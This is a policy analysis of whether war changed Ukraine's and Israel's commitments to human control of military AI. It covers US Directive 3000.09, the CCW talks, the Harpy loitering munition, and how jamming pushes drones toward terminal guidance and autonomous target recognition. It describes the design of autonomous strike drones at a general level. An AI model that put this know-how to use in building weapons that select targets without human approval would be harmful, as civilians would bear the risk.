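# How wartime pressure changes states' commitments to human control of military AI

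## Human control of weapons and how to tell whether a commitment has changed

Human control of weapons is the principle that people decide when a weapon kills and are accountable for the result. It became a subject of diplomacy in the 2010s, as armies began to use software to help find, choose and strike targets. The United States issued a military rule on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and states began formal expert talks at the United Nations in 2017. Many governments have since promised, in ministry rules, conference declarations or ministers' speeches, that a person will stay in charge.

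A government at peace gives up little by promising to keep people in control of weapons. It gives up more when its army runs short of soldiers, or when the enemy cuts the radio links through which people steer their weapons. Ukraine has been under this pressure since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and Israel has faced it in the wars that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 2023. Taiwan is arming against a possible Chinese invasion. A single attack involves several decisions, and whether war changed these governments' commitments depends on which of those decisions they had promised to leave to people.

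### One attack, from launch to impact

A crew attacking an armoured vehicle may send one small first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using the picture from its camera. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the usual crew on either side of the war in Ukraine at three to six people: a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor feeds and radio interference, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike.

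Before take-off, the commander picks a stretch of road or a reported position, which a scout may have spotted or software may have proposed. The pilot steers the drone in flight, though navigation software can hold the course where satellite signals fail. Over the area, the vehicle is detected either by the pilot watching the video or by automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data without a person pointing them out. In this crew, the commander then decides whether to hit this particular vehicle, given whoever is standing near it. Most of the legal argument is about that decision. If the commander decides to strike, the pilot dives the drone or hands the last stretch to terminal guidance, software that steers it to a target, usually one the pilot has already marked.

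The pilot can pull away until impact, as long as the radio link holds. Jamming (radio interference that cuts a drone's control link, video or satellite navigation), hills or distance can break that link. According to CSIS, most drones then crash or drift off course. If a drone keeps flying, its software handles whatever decisions its makers assigned to it.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The classification depends on who chooses the target, not who flies the weapon. Under the directive, a drone that homes in on a target by itself is only "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator chose that target. The operator may choose a group, but it must be a specific one, such as a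 particular column of tanks rather than any tank of a given model. If a crew marks one vehicle and software steers the drone into it, a person selected the target. If the crew sends the same drone to a map square to hit whatever tank its software finds there, the crew has used an autonomous weapon. Someone watching nearby could not tell the two attacks apart, which is one reason evidence about practice is so hard to get.

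With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece on Ukraine's front line, gives the Octopus interceptor as an example of a weapon with a human on the loop. Its designers meant it to destroy incoming Russian drones without waiting for someone to approve each shot. Under the US definition, a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, though public statements often blur this point. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and even specialists use the term inconsistently. The CSIS paper says on one page that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, and on another that Russia is already fielding fully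 autonomous systems in Ukraine. A claim that an army does or does not use autonomous weapons is therefore of little use unless we know which decision the speaker means.

A targeting decision-support system proposes people or places to attack and leaves the strike to people. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, or more than one a minute. People still validate the targets, so the platform falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) treats such software as a separate problem. CSIS would widen the definition to include any software that can select targets and direct force without an operator. A US House committee's defence bill for 2027 would go part of the way by extending Directive 3000.09 to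 mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. For now, a state can fully keep a promise about autonomous weapons while software does most of the target selection.

The disputed standard of "meaningful human control" is an attempt to close that gap. It requires a person to understand, decide on and answer for an attack, not merely press a button. Nobody has agreed how to measure it. The Cipher Brief piece offers one practical sign of trouble, an approval rate near 100 per cent among reviewers under heavy load. Good software might also earn high approval, so such a rate is a reason to investigate but not proof of a problem by itself.

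### The law and the UN talks

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every attack, whatever the weapon. Attackers must direct force only at fighters and military objects (distinction). They must hold off when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). They must also take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify a target (precautions). None of these rules mentions a human in the loop, though Human Rights Watch argues that all of them presuppose an attacker who can foresee how the weapon will behave and has the time and information to judge. War most affects which precautions are "feasible". A platoon under drone attack can check less than a staff planning a strike days ahead, and the law allows for that. Human Rights Watch adds that an army that chooses a fast, AI-driven method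 cannot then plead that it had no time to check. But Human Rights Watch campaigns for new limits, and armies that prize speed have strong reason to resist its reading.

Before an army fields a new weapon, a legal review assesses whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires parties to conduct these reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol and conducts reviews under its own policy. A state's own lawyers carry out the review and don't have to publish it. Reviews work better for a weapon that stays the same for twenty years than for one whose software changes between batches. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as common knowledge that battlefield technology in the war in Ukraine changes faster than militaries can keep up. The US directive tries to address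 this problem by requiring legal review of modifications as well as new systems, but lawyers can still judge only what testers have found.

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. The CCW's expert group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019 and worked under its latest mandate towards a Review Conference in November 2026. At the group's March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), over 70 states backed a binding standard of human control, while the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Because a common text can go no further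 than the least willing state allows, the talks are more useful as a record of what each government will and won't sign.

### How firmly a promise binds

Treaties are the most binding kind of commitment. A state that wants to leave one must give formal notice. Under the CCW, the notice period is one year, and a state that is fighting in an armed conflict when the year ends stays bound until the conflict is over. But no treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so states' only commitments at this level come from the general law just described.

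National law comes next, since a government usually needs its legislature to change it and courts may enforce it. A ministry rule ranks below national law because, although it binds soldiers and officials, the ministry can rewrite it by itself. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 is a ministry rule. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it covers only the Department of Defense, not the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad. Congress has begun to build on the directive through legislation. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, concerns an enacted provision on notifying waivers of the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that would put the directive's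 central formula and review process into statute. The draft would also require ways to interrupt an attack and records of how a system selected its targets.

The remaining kinds of promise create no legal duty. A government endorses a political declaration in its own name, as with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Human Rights Watch objects that such declarations use abstract language about "responsibility" and may obscure states' existing duties. A vote for a UN General Assembly resolution is a weaker commitment, because the wording is a compromise and the government can vote differently the next year. An official's remark is the weakest, though it may be the only evidence available for a secretive army.

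This order ranks commitments by how legally firm they are, not by how well they are obeyed. A ministry rule that commanders apply every day may affect more attacks than a treaty no one enforces. The order is still useful because it shows how much a government had to do to change course. A government must act publicly to leave a treaty, but it can drop a position stated only in a remark by not repeating it.

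### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

A commitment's wording can give a state as much freedom as its legal status does. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming objects when an attack is too fast or too large for operators to handle themselves.

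"Appropriate" has no clear definition, as the Arms Control Association notes, and American diplomats defend the vagueness as deliberate. The Lieber Institute article illustrates their reasoning with a defensive counter-drone system, which may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a city. That reasoning is fair, but the vagueness also means that no outsider can show a breach, because they would first have to say how much judgment was appropriate. Other governments and NATO use the same adjective. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

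The directive also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior officials' review in cases of "urgent military need." The waiver does not change the directive's wording on human judgment or the armed services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews. A department at war could therefore keep the wording of its central commitment while skipping the senior officials' check on whether a weapon meets it.

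### Comparing before and after

A researcher can judge whether a commitment has changed by first comparing its wording before the war with the wording now in force. The next step is to compare the decisions people made in an ordinary attack before the war with those they make now. The last is to find out who enforces the rule and what happens to someone who breaks it.

Four verdicts are possible. A state has kept a commitment if both the words and the practice stand. It has reinterpreted the commitment if the words stand but mean less, for instance when "a person decides" comes to include glancing at a list for a few seconds. It has abandoned the commitment if it withdraws the words or openly breaks them. In other cases the state never made the commitment, and critics are holding it to a promise that its officials, read closely, did not give. When the text forbids something and soldiers do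 it anyway, enforcement helps show which verdict applies. If the ministry investigates and stops them, the commitment is damaged but still in force. If the ministry knows and does nothing, it has reinterpreted the commitment, even if the published text is unchanged.

Directive 3000.09 shows the limits of this test. Its formula survived the 2023 revision unchanged, as CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, emphasised. But DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would go through it. The department that wants the weapons also enforces the directive, under congressional oversight. From 2012 to 2023, then, the United States kept the text, but outsiders can say little about how it was applied. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego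 (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. The passages on those three subjects are the ones to compare when the new text appears.

### Why a change in wartime may not come from the war

Military technology improves during a war whether or not the war causes the improvement. In 2025 British forces tried out a prototype digital targeting system, Project ASGARD, at a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters said it cut the time from detection to strike from hours or days to minutes. Britain had not been invaded, so if targeting in Ukraine or Israel sped up over the same years, some of that would probably have happened anyway. The effects of wartime pressure and technical progress are hard to separate, though, because war also drives technical progress.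 Delta, the software that connects Ukraine's drones and sensors, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and it gained applications one at a time as the fighting required them. The order of events and the reasons officials gave at the time can help separate the two. If an army loosened a rule soon after jamming grounded its drones, and cited the jamming, that is better evidence of wartime pressure than a rule that lapsed when a new product arrived.

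States that are not under attack also change position. The United States has ordered a rewrite of its directive. The Arms Control Association reports that the country also now requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that early in 2026 it took coercive steps against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the forces. The command is due to start work by October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Also in September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026) that a UN draft no longer required a person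 to check a target before a strike, and attributed the change to the United States and Russia.

The United States is an imperfect peacetime comparison because it began an air campaign against Iran in February 2026, but it was not facing an invasion. If Ukraine or Israel softened its language on human control while the United States was doing the same, fear for the country's survival can explain only the part of the shift that the United States did not share.

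## What Ukraine and Israel had committed to before their wars

Ukraine's war can be dated from 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and sent arms and troops into the Donbas, or from February 2022, when Russia launched the full-scale invasion. Ukraine was already at war by the first date when CCW states met to discuss autonomous weapons, in May 2014. Its record before 2022 can therefore serve as a baseline for changes after the full-scale invasion, but not as a peacetime baseline.

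Israel's baseline has a milder form of the same problem. Israel had fought in Gaza in 2014 and 2021, so its officials had good reason to expect more fighting when they drafted its positions, although the wars that followed October 2023 were far larger than anything in the previous decade.

### Ukraine's near-silence on autonomous weapons

In November 2013, a few months before Russia took Crimea, Ukraine supported the proposal to open talks on autonomous weapons. A 2020 Human Rights Watch survey of national positions found that Ukraine had since neither explained its views on removing human control nor commented on a ban. Its diplomats attended the CCW meetings of 2015 and 2016 but missed those of 2014 and 2017 to 2019. They may have said little at the meetings they attended. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists Israel but not Ukraine among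 the speakers in the opening debate that April.

The fighting in the east does not explain Ukraine's absence well, because Ukraine attended in 2015, during some of the heaviest fighting in the Donbas, and stopped coming after the front had settled. It also continued to discuss limits on other weapons during the war. In 2018 its delegation told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee about small arms, export controls and the mines along the contact line. It brought up the CCW only for the convention's role in dealing with explosive remnants of war, and did not mention autonomous weapons. In an undated speech from the same period, Ukraine said that it fully complied with the CCW and the landmine ban despite the "hybrid" war against it. Autonomous weapons were probably a low priority for a country whose immediate problem was Russian artillery and mines.

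Ukraine came closest to stating a position in August 2019, when it aligned itself with the European Union's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a statement to that month's CCW session. Ukraine probably contributed little to the text, since the EU often invites neighbouring states to add their names to its statements and Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine as absent from the 2019 meetings. The EU called for a common understanding of the type and degree of human control that the law of armed conflict requires. It also welcomed ten guiding principles from the expert group and encouraged states to consider them in their own policies. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report* (2018), the group had noted in its 2018 report that people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons.

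Joining one of the EU's statements is weak evidence that Ukraine had a settled policy. A government could endorse all of this one and still let a drone pick its own target, because the EU proposed that states work out how much control the law demands and did not say that a person must approve each attack. Ukraine also did not join the European Union's *EU Statement* (2019), which dealt that March with the human element in the use of lethal force, although Georgia did.

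The August text did restate one binding duty, to review new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol. Ukraine has been a party to the protocol since 1990, so it had to conduct these reviews regardless of the EU text. Apart from the general law of armed conflict, this was Ukraine's strongest commitment relevant to autonomous weapons before 2022. But a reviewer could still approve a drone that chooses its own targets, for example to attack tanks in an area that civilians have left.

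Ukrainian law contains no firmer commitment. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers events up to December 2024, found that Ukraine had no definition of "autonomous weapons system" in legislation or policy. Ukrainians often used the term for any unmanned machine with basic automatic functions. An army can require a person to approve every strike without defining autonomy. Human Rights Watch's survey records no such order from before 2022, but it covers diplomacy and could easily have missed an internal military instruction.

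On this evidence, Ukraine had not promised before the full-scale invasion that a person would approve each attack. It adopted its rule on final targeting during the war, which seems to have prompted that commitment and also created pressure to break it.

### Israel's wording on human judgment

Israel had not pledged to forgo fully autonomous weapons. It attended every CCW meeting on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2019 and repeatedly explained its views. In April 2015, Israel and the United States were the only states to say explicitly that they were keeping the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2015).

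In *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Yaron (2016), Israel's deputy representative at the disarmament talks in Geneva, told the other delegations that it was "safe to assume" human judgment would be an integral part of any process to introduce such weapons. Yaron said people would exercise that judgment during research, development, programming, testing, review, approval and the decision to employ the weapon. Segev (2019), speaking for the foreign ministry's arms control department in *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, was firmer, saying that human judgment would "always" be part of the process. Segev said this would apply throughout the weapon's life cycle, from development and acquisition to operational planning and deployment.

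Both lists end when a commander sends the weapon out, and neither includes choosing a particular target or approving a particular strike. This suggests that no person has to be exercising judgment when the weapon finds something to hit, although a listener could reasonably take "throughout the life cycle" to include that moment, and neither diplomat ruled that reading out. *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Antebi, 2018) summarises an April 2018 statement that also points to the narrower reading. In it, Israel objected to describing autonomous weapons as systems that "make decisions by themselves", because people operate all weapons. If designing and launching a weapon is enough to count as human judgment, then every weapon meets that standard and the promise excludes almost nothing.

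Segev did put one condition on commanders. Whoever decides to use the weapon is responsible for using it lawfully and, where the law requires it, should limit its use to a certain area or period. Such limits could matter a good deal in practice, since a weapon that searches one valley for twenty minutes will encounter fewer unexpected situations than one that searches a province all day. However, commanders already had this duty under the law of armed conflict, and they also judge whether a limit is needed.

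Yaron's and Segev's promises covered only weapons, and neither mentioned targeting decision-support systems. Much of the criticism of Israel since 2023 concerns decision-support software, so the 2019 formula is of little help to critics, who have to rely on the general law or on what the army has said about its own procedures.

### The review of new weapons

Israel accepts a duty to review new weapons, but not under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol, which it never joined. Yaron said that the article does not bind Israel but that binding directives of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) require legal review, and called such review the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) obscured the source of Israel's duty when it listed Israel among states that had described the reviews "required by" the article.

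As Yaron described the procedure, a military lawyer, advised by engineers, operational staff and health experts, examines a weapon before the army formally approves the project. The lawyer asks whether soldiers can use the weapon discriminately, whether its design would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty or customary law restricts it. If the weapon is lawful only under certain conditions, the reviewers must have those conditions written into the army's operational directives. If Israel requires someone to approve each target of a given weapon, that rule could well be in such a directive, where outsiders could not read it.

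This review is the most concrete commitment Israel made, but it has gaps that matter in wartime. The lawyer considers only a weapon's planned uses and the normal circumstances of its use, and need not foresee the unusual uses that armies at war often find. The review covers only weapons for the IDF's own use, so it gives no assurance about weapons that Israeli companies sell abroad.

### Israel's case against a treaty

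Israel rejected calls to negotiate a new treaty on autonomous weapons, partly on humanitarian grounds. According to Human Rights Watch, it urged states to keep an open mind because future systems might comply with the law better than human soldiers do. Israel also argued that the debate was too speculative, and in November 2017 its delegation asked for realistic discussion without "apocalyptic scenarios".

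Israel also wanted the discussion to stay in the CCW. Yaron (2016), in *5th Review Conference CCW*, praised the convention as the only forum that includes all the most relevant actors and balances military against humanitarian needs. In 2019, Maayan, in *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, again called it the appropriate forum and urged states to keep to the agreed mandate. Human Rights Watch lists Iran and Egypt, both in Israel's region, as outside the convention, which seems at odds with the claim about relevant actors. The CCW's consensus rule is a simpler explanation for Israel's preference.

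Israel may have adjusted its language between 2019 and October 2023. Its main positions probably didn't change, because in a 2024 submission to the UN it still defended the possible benefits of autonomous weapons and the importance of the CCW.

### The Harpy

The Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft with an explosive charge, which Israel Aerospace Industries makes for destroying enemy radars. Its crew picks an area and launches it. The aircraft flies there and circles, for several hours if necessary, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*. When its sensor detects the right kind of radar signal, the software steers the aircraft into the transmitter and the charge explodes. Nobody approves that particular target, and the crew may not know at launch whether the area contains a radar at all.

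Under the US definition this makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon, though it is easier to justify than most. An air-defence radar is a military object and its signal helps to identify it, so distinction is simpler than for software that has to tell a soldier from a farmer in a camera image. Proportionality is harder because the sensor detects a transmitter but not the people living next to it. Nobody will assess the risk to them after launch, so the crew has to consider beforehand who might be near a radar in that area.

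Israel's stated position allowed the Harpy. Segev asked for human judgment in development, planning and deployment. People design the Harpy and decide which signals it will attack, and a commander chooses where and when to release it. Israel is very unlikely to have adopted wording that ruled out one of its own well-known products, though a strong reading of "throughout their life-cycle" would count against the weapon.

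Human Rights Watch quotes Israel as saying in November 2013 that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist currently", even though the Harpy had been on the market for years. Israel must have been using a narrower definition than the American one, perhaps limited to machines that set their own goals. By that definition, much of what Ukraine and Israel have used since would not count as autonomous either.

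Knowing which weapon was used does not always show whether a person chose the target. Antebi wrote in 2018 that the Harop, a relative of the Harpy, could find and attack targets without human intervention, for example by homing in on radar signals. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026) describes the Harop as a weapon that searches by itself while a person supervises remotely and can abort the attack. It says that other weapons in the family, including the Mini-Harpy, offer a choice between a mode with more autonomy against transmitting radars and one with a person in the loop. Azerbaijan reportedly killed seven people with a Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh, and some called them the first victims of a "killer robot". Antebi points out that outsiders do not know whether the Harop was operating autonomously.

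Israeli practice could also be stricter than Israel's statements. Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, has considerable autonomy and targets objects, not people, but Antebi reports that Israel still required a person to approve the decision to fire. The statements by Yaron and Segev did not require this, so Israel could have dropped the approval step during a heavy barrage without breaking its word in Geneva. A comparison of diplomatic texts would not have revealed the change.

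### What limits would have cost Israel

Antebi, a researcher at the Israeli think tank INSS, argued in an October 2018 paper that Israel faced serious threats and would want to keep its right to use autonomous systems in self-defence. In Antebi's view, Israel therefore had no incentive to support a pre-emptive ban, or any restriction on future fighting that went beyond existing law. The paper discusses Israel's interests more openly than diplomats' speeches do.

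Israel also had exports at stake. For part of the decade it had sold more unmanned aircraft abroad than any other country. Foreign sources named China, Germany, India, South Korea, Turkey, Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan among the buyers of the Harpy and similar weapons. According to Antebi, few governments objected to these weapons in 2018, but the UN debate might lead to a ban on them.

Antebi also feared that Israel would accept limits that did not bind its enemies, since Lebanon and Iran had not signed the CCW. This was wrong about Lebanon, which ratified the convention in 2017 according to Human Rights Watch. But Lebanon could still have stayed out of a ban, because a new protocol binds only the states that choose to join it.

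Antebi argued that Israel's international standing was too vulnerable for it to oppose most CCW members alone, and that it should work with states that had similar interests. If the United States and Russia rejected regulation or withdrew from the process, Israel could more easily do the same. Meanwhile, Antebi suggested, Israel should consider publishing an internal rule modelled on the American directive, which Antebi wrongly took to forbid weapons with no human in the loop. The rule would guide manufacturers and commanders and show other governments that Israel took the risks seriously, and Israel could keep the right to cancel it if international events required.

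Antebi was not speaking for the government, so the proposal does not prove what the defence ministry thought. But it implies that Israel had no public rule of this kind in 2018. It also shows that, five years before the war in Gaza, an Israeli analyst who favoured a rule counted on being able to withdraw it.

### The promises in force

This record contains no public promise by either state that a person would approve each attack. Ukraine had barely taken a position, and Israel's position allowed for the Harpy. If either army later let a weapon select its own target, that alone would not show that its government had abandoned a pre-war commitment, though the government could still have broken the law of armed conflict or a promise it made after the war began.

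| State | Promise | Exact wording | Legal weight | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Israel | People stay responsible for the use of weapons (2018) | "human responsibility must be retained", in Digital Watch's summary | None: conclusion of the CCW expert group | Nobody |
| Ukraine | Work out how much human control the law requires (2019) | "a common understanding on the necessary extent and type of human control" | None: EU statement that Ukraine joined | Nobody |
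| Ukraine | Review new weapons | "such legal reviews must be conducted" | Treaty duty under Article 36 | Ukraine's own authorities; other parties could protest |
| Ukraine | A person approves each attack | No promise found | – | – |
| Israel | Keep human judgment in the process (2019) | "human judgment will always be an integral part of any process regarding LAWS" | None: diplomatic statement | Nobody outside the Israeli government |
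| Israel | Limit area or time where the law requires it (2019) | "the human should limit the system's operation" | Diplomatic statement, resting on the binding law of armed conflict | Israeli commanders and military justice |
| Israel | Review new weapons (2016) | "the weapon in question undergoes a legal review" | IDF directive, not a treaty duty | The IDF and its lawyers |
| Israel | A person approves each attack | No promise found | – | – |

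## How jamming moves the attack decision from the pilot to the drone

Ukraine began the full-scale war with no known rule that a person must approve each attack. Drone pilots still made that decision, because an ordinary first-person-view drone needs someone to fly it into the target. Jamming weakened this practical guarantee. If it cuts the pilot's connection shortly before impact, the attack fails unless the drone can finish it alone, so engineers built drones that could complete attacks without a pilot. CSIS found no formal strategy behind the change. Developers were responding to Russian countermeasures, the market and China's restrictions on selling parts.

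### How a pilot loses the drone

The pilot needs two radio signals, one bringing video back from the drone and one carrying commands to it. A jammer drowns them out with stronger noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian troops protect valuable vehicles and positions with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 250 metres in nine seconds, so the pilot may lose control only seconds before the hit. Larger, generator-powered jammers can break the link much earlier. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers along the front line made it hard to keep contact with drones from the moment of launch (Institute for the Study of War, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, 2025). Ukraine's jammers often interfere with its own drones too.

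Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and are more likely to do so as a drone descends. Even an intact link can be slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 50 km/h moves roughly 30 to 40 metres. Guidance software would therefore help Ukrainian pilots even if Russia had no jammers.

Better radios are one way to counter jamming. The American company Shield AI gave its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft a stronger, frequency-hopping link, and in 2024 the aircraft passed a Ukrainian range test against seven jammers. But crews that may use up eight small drones on one target need a cheaper countermeasure.

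### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries its video and commands, so it has no radio link for the enemy to jam. The decision to attack stays entirely with the pilot, who looks for the target, steers the drone until impact and can call off the attack at any point. But the drone has to carry the weight of the reel and can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

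Russian forces gained an advantage with cable drones from mid-2024. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies turned to cable while machine vision was still immature. The shift continued after the software improved. In *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, Vivdych (2026) reports that cable drones made up 70 per cent of the drones the Guard was using in September 2026, up from about a fifth.

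The success of cable makes it hard to argue that jamming alone forces an army to give up human control. Where a cable can reach the target, the army can avoid jamming and keep the pilot in charge. Autonomy also offers longer range, requires less skill and puts fewer people near the front, where drone crews are prime targets. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its operators in one week.

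### Terminal guidance on a target the pilot has marked

A guidance module consists of a camera, a small computer and software. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells one for about $50 to $100 that fits where a drone's front camera normally sits. In a demonstration that CSIS researchers watched, the pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone. A separate neural network kept correcting the outline of the target as it moved.

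The simplest trackers store a patch of the image and look for the same patch in each new frame. They hold no information about what the patch shows, so they would follow a bus as readily as a tank. At this step, distinguishing military targets from civilian ones is still entirely the pilot's job.

VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, also helps the drone reach the target area. When jamming begins, a warning appears on the screen, and the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot has found a target and locked on, the drone dives by itself, though the pilot can still adjust its course towards a weak spot in the armour if the link holds.

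If the link fails, the pilot can no longer break off the attack, which matters more the farther the drone is from its target when it locks on. CSIS reports that recognition range rose from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 11 seconds to reach its target from 300 metres, 36 seconds from one kilometre and 72 seconds from two. In 72 seconds, a civilian car can drive up beside a parked armoured vehicle, and without the link nobody could call off the attack.

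The weapon remains semi-autonomous under the American definition because a person has chosen the target. An army could equip all its drones with terminal guidance and still keep a promise that a person selects each target.

### Automatic target recognition with the pilot's approval

With automatic target recognition, the software also finds and classifies the target before tracking it. Developers train a neural network to classify targets by feeding it many labelled images until it can sort new ones into the same categories. The Ukrainian module ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, came with a model that its makers had trained on openly available images. The model's categories include tanks, artillery, trucks, infantry and civilian cars.

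Developers can now get better training data. Ukraine is letting up to 12 British companies train models on 5 million frames of real combat held on Avengers Labs, a protected Ukrainian platform, without removing the data from it (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

The pilot still formally makes the attack decision by accepting or rejecting a box that the software draws around a target. But a soldier in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) praises the software because it can frame a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who approves such a box is trusting the software to have identified the target correctly.

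The pilot could fly closer to look, if jamming doesn't cut the link first. If the software marks a vehicle at one kilometre and a portable jammer cuts the link at 300 metres, a pilot flying the drone at 100 km/h has 25 seconds of video to check the target. A larger jammer may leave no time at all. The pilot is also likely to pay less attention to whatever the software leaves unmarked, including people near the target.

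Software can offer several of these arrangements on one drone. RBC-Ukraine reports that The Fourth Law's module has a manual tracking mode, an AI targeting mode and a neural-network mode for armoured targets. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones could pick out a target, lock on and strike with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to LB.ua's *«Спинити розвиток уже неможливо»* (2026). "Without a pilot" may mean only that the drone finishes its dive after losing contact, or it may mean that nobody approves the target.

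### Searching an area with no link

If the crew expects no contact with the drone after launch, it has to decide beforehand whether to send the drone and set the area, the kinds of target and perhaps a time limit. The software then selects and attacks a particular target, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone running Scaleout's software flew over a snowy range and detected several objects. The software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to it and dropped an explosive. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), people had set the mission and its limits and kept a pilot on standby with a continuous link, but the pilot never intervened. The pilot could have used the link to stop the drone, but nobody could do so if wartime jamming cut it.

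In Ukraine, ZIR's makers told CSIS that they were working towards missions in which a drone would find and destroy targets within a set zone without a communication link. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* cites an engineer who described a "Terminator" test near Bakhmut in which drones with no such link reportedly killed soldiers.

A drone that attacks without approval uses much the same equipment as one that recognises a target and waits for the pilot's approval: a camera, a computer, a trained model and a tracker. Besides improving navigation, a developer may need to change little more than the instruction to wait. The crew then has control only before launch, as with the Harpy, but finding a target with a camera is harder than homing in on radar signals, as the Harpy does.

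### How recognition fails, and why commanders care

Both armies set out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and hide the real ones. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make the picture less clear, and built-up areas confuse both software and experienced operators. A tracker can also lose a target that a person has correctly chosen. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

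Developers disagree about how good the software is. ZIR's makers told CSIS that it could detect targets up to one kilometre away. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, another Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras may explain part of the gap, but companies also have an interest in quoting their best results.

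Telling friend from enemy is hard when both armies drive similar Soviet-designed vehicles. Telling soldiers from civilians is harder still, because it often depends on behaviour, and soldiers also travel in civilian cars. The law protects a surrendering soldier, but he looks like other infantry, and CSIS mentions no ZIR category for him. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to LB.ua, analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen the target itself. It is hard to tell from wreckage whether the software made a mistake or its makers meant it to attack such places.

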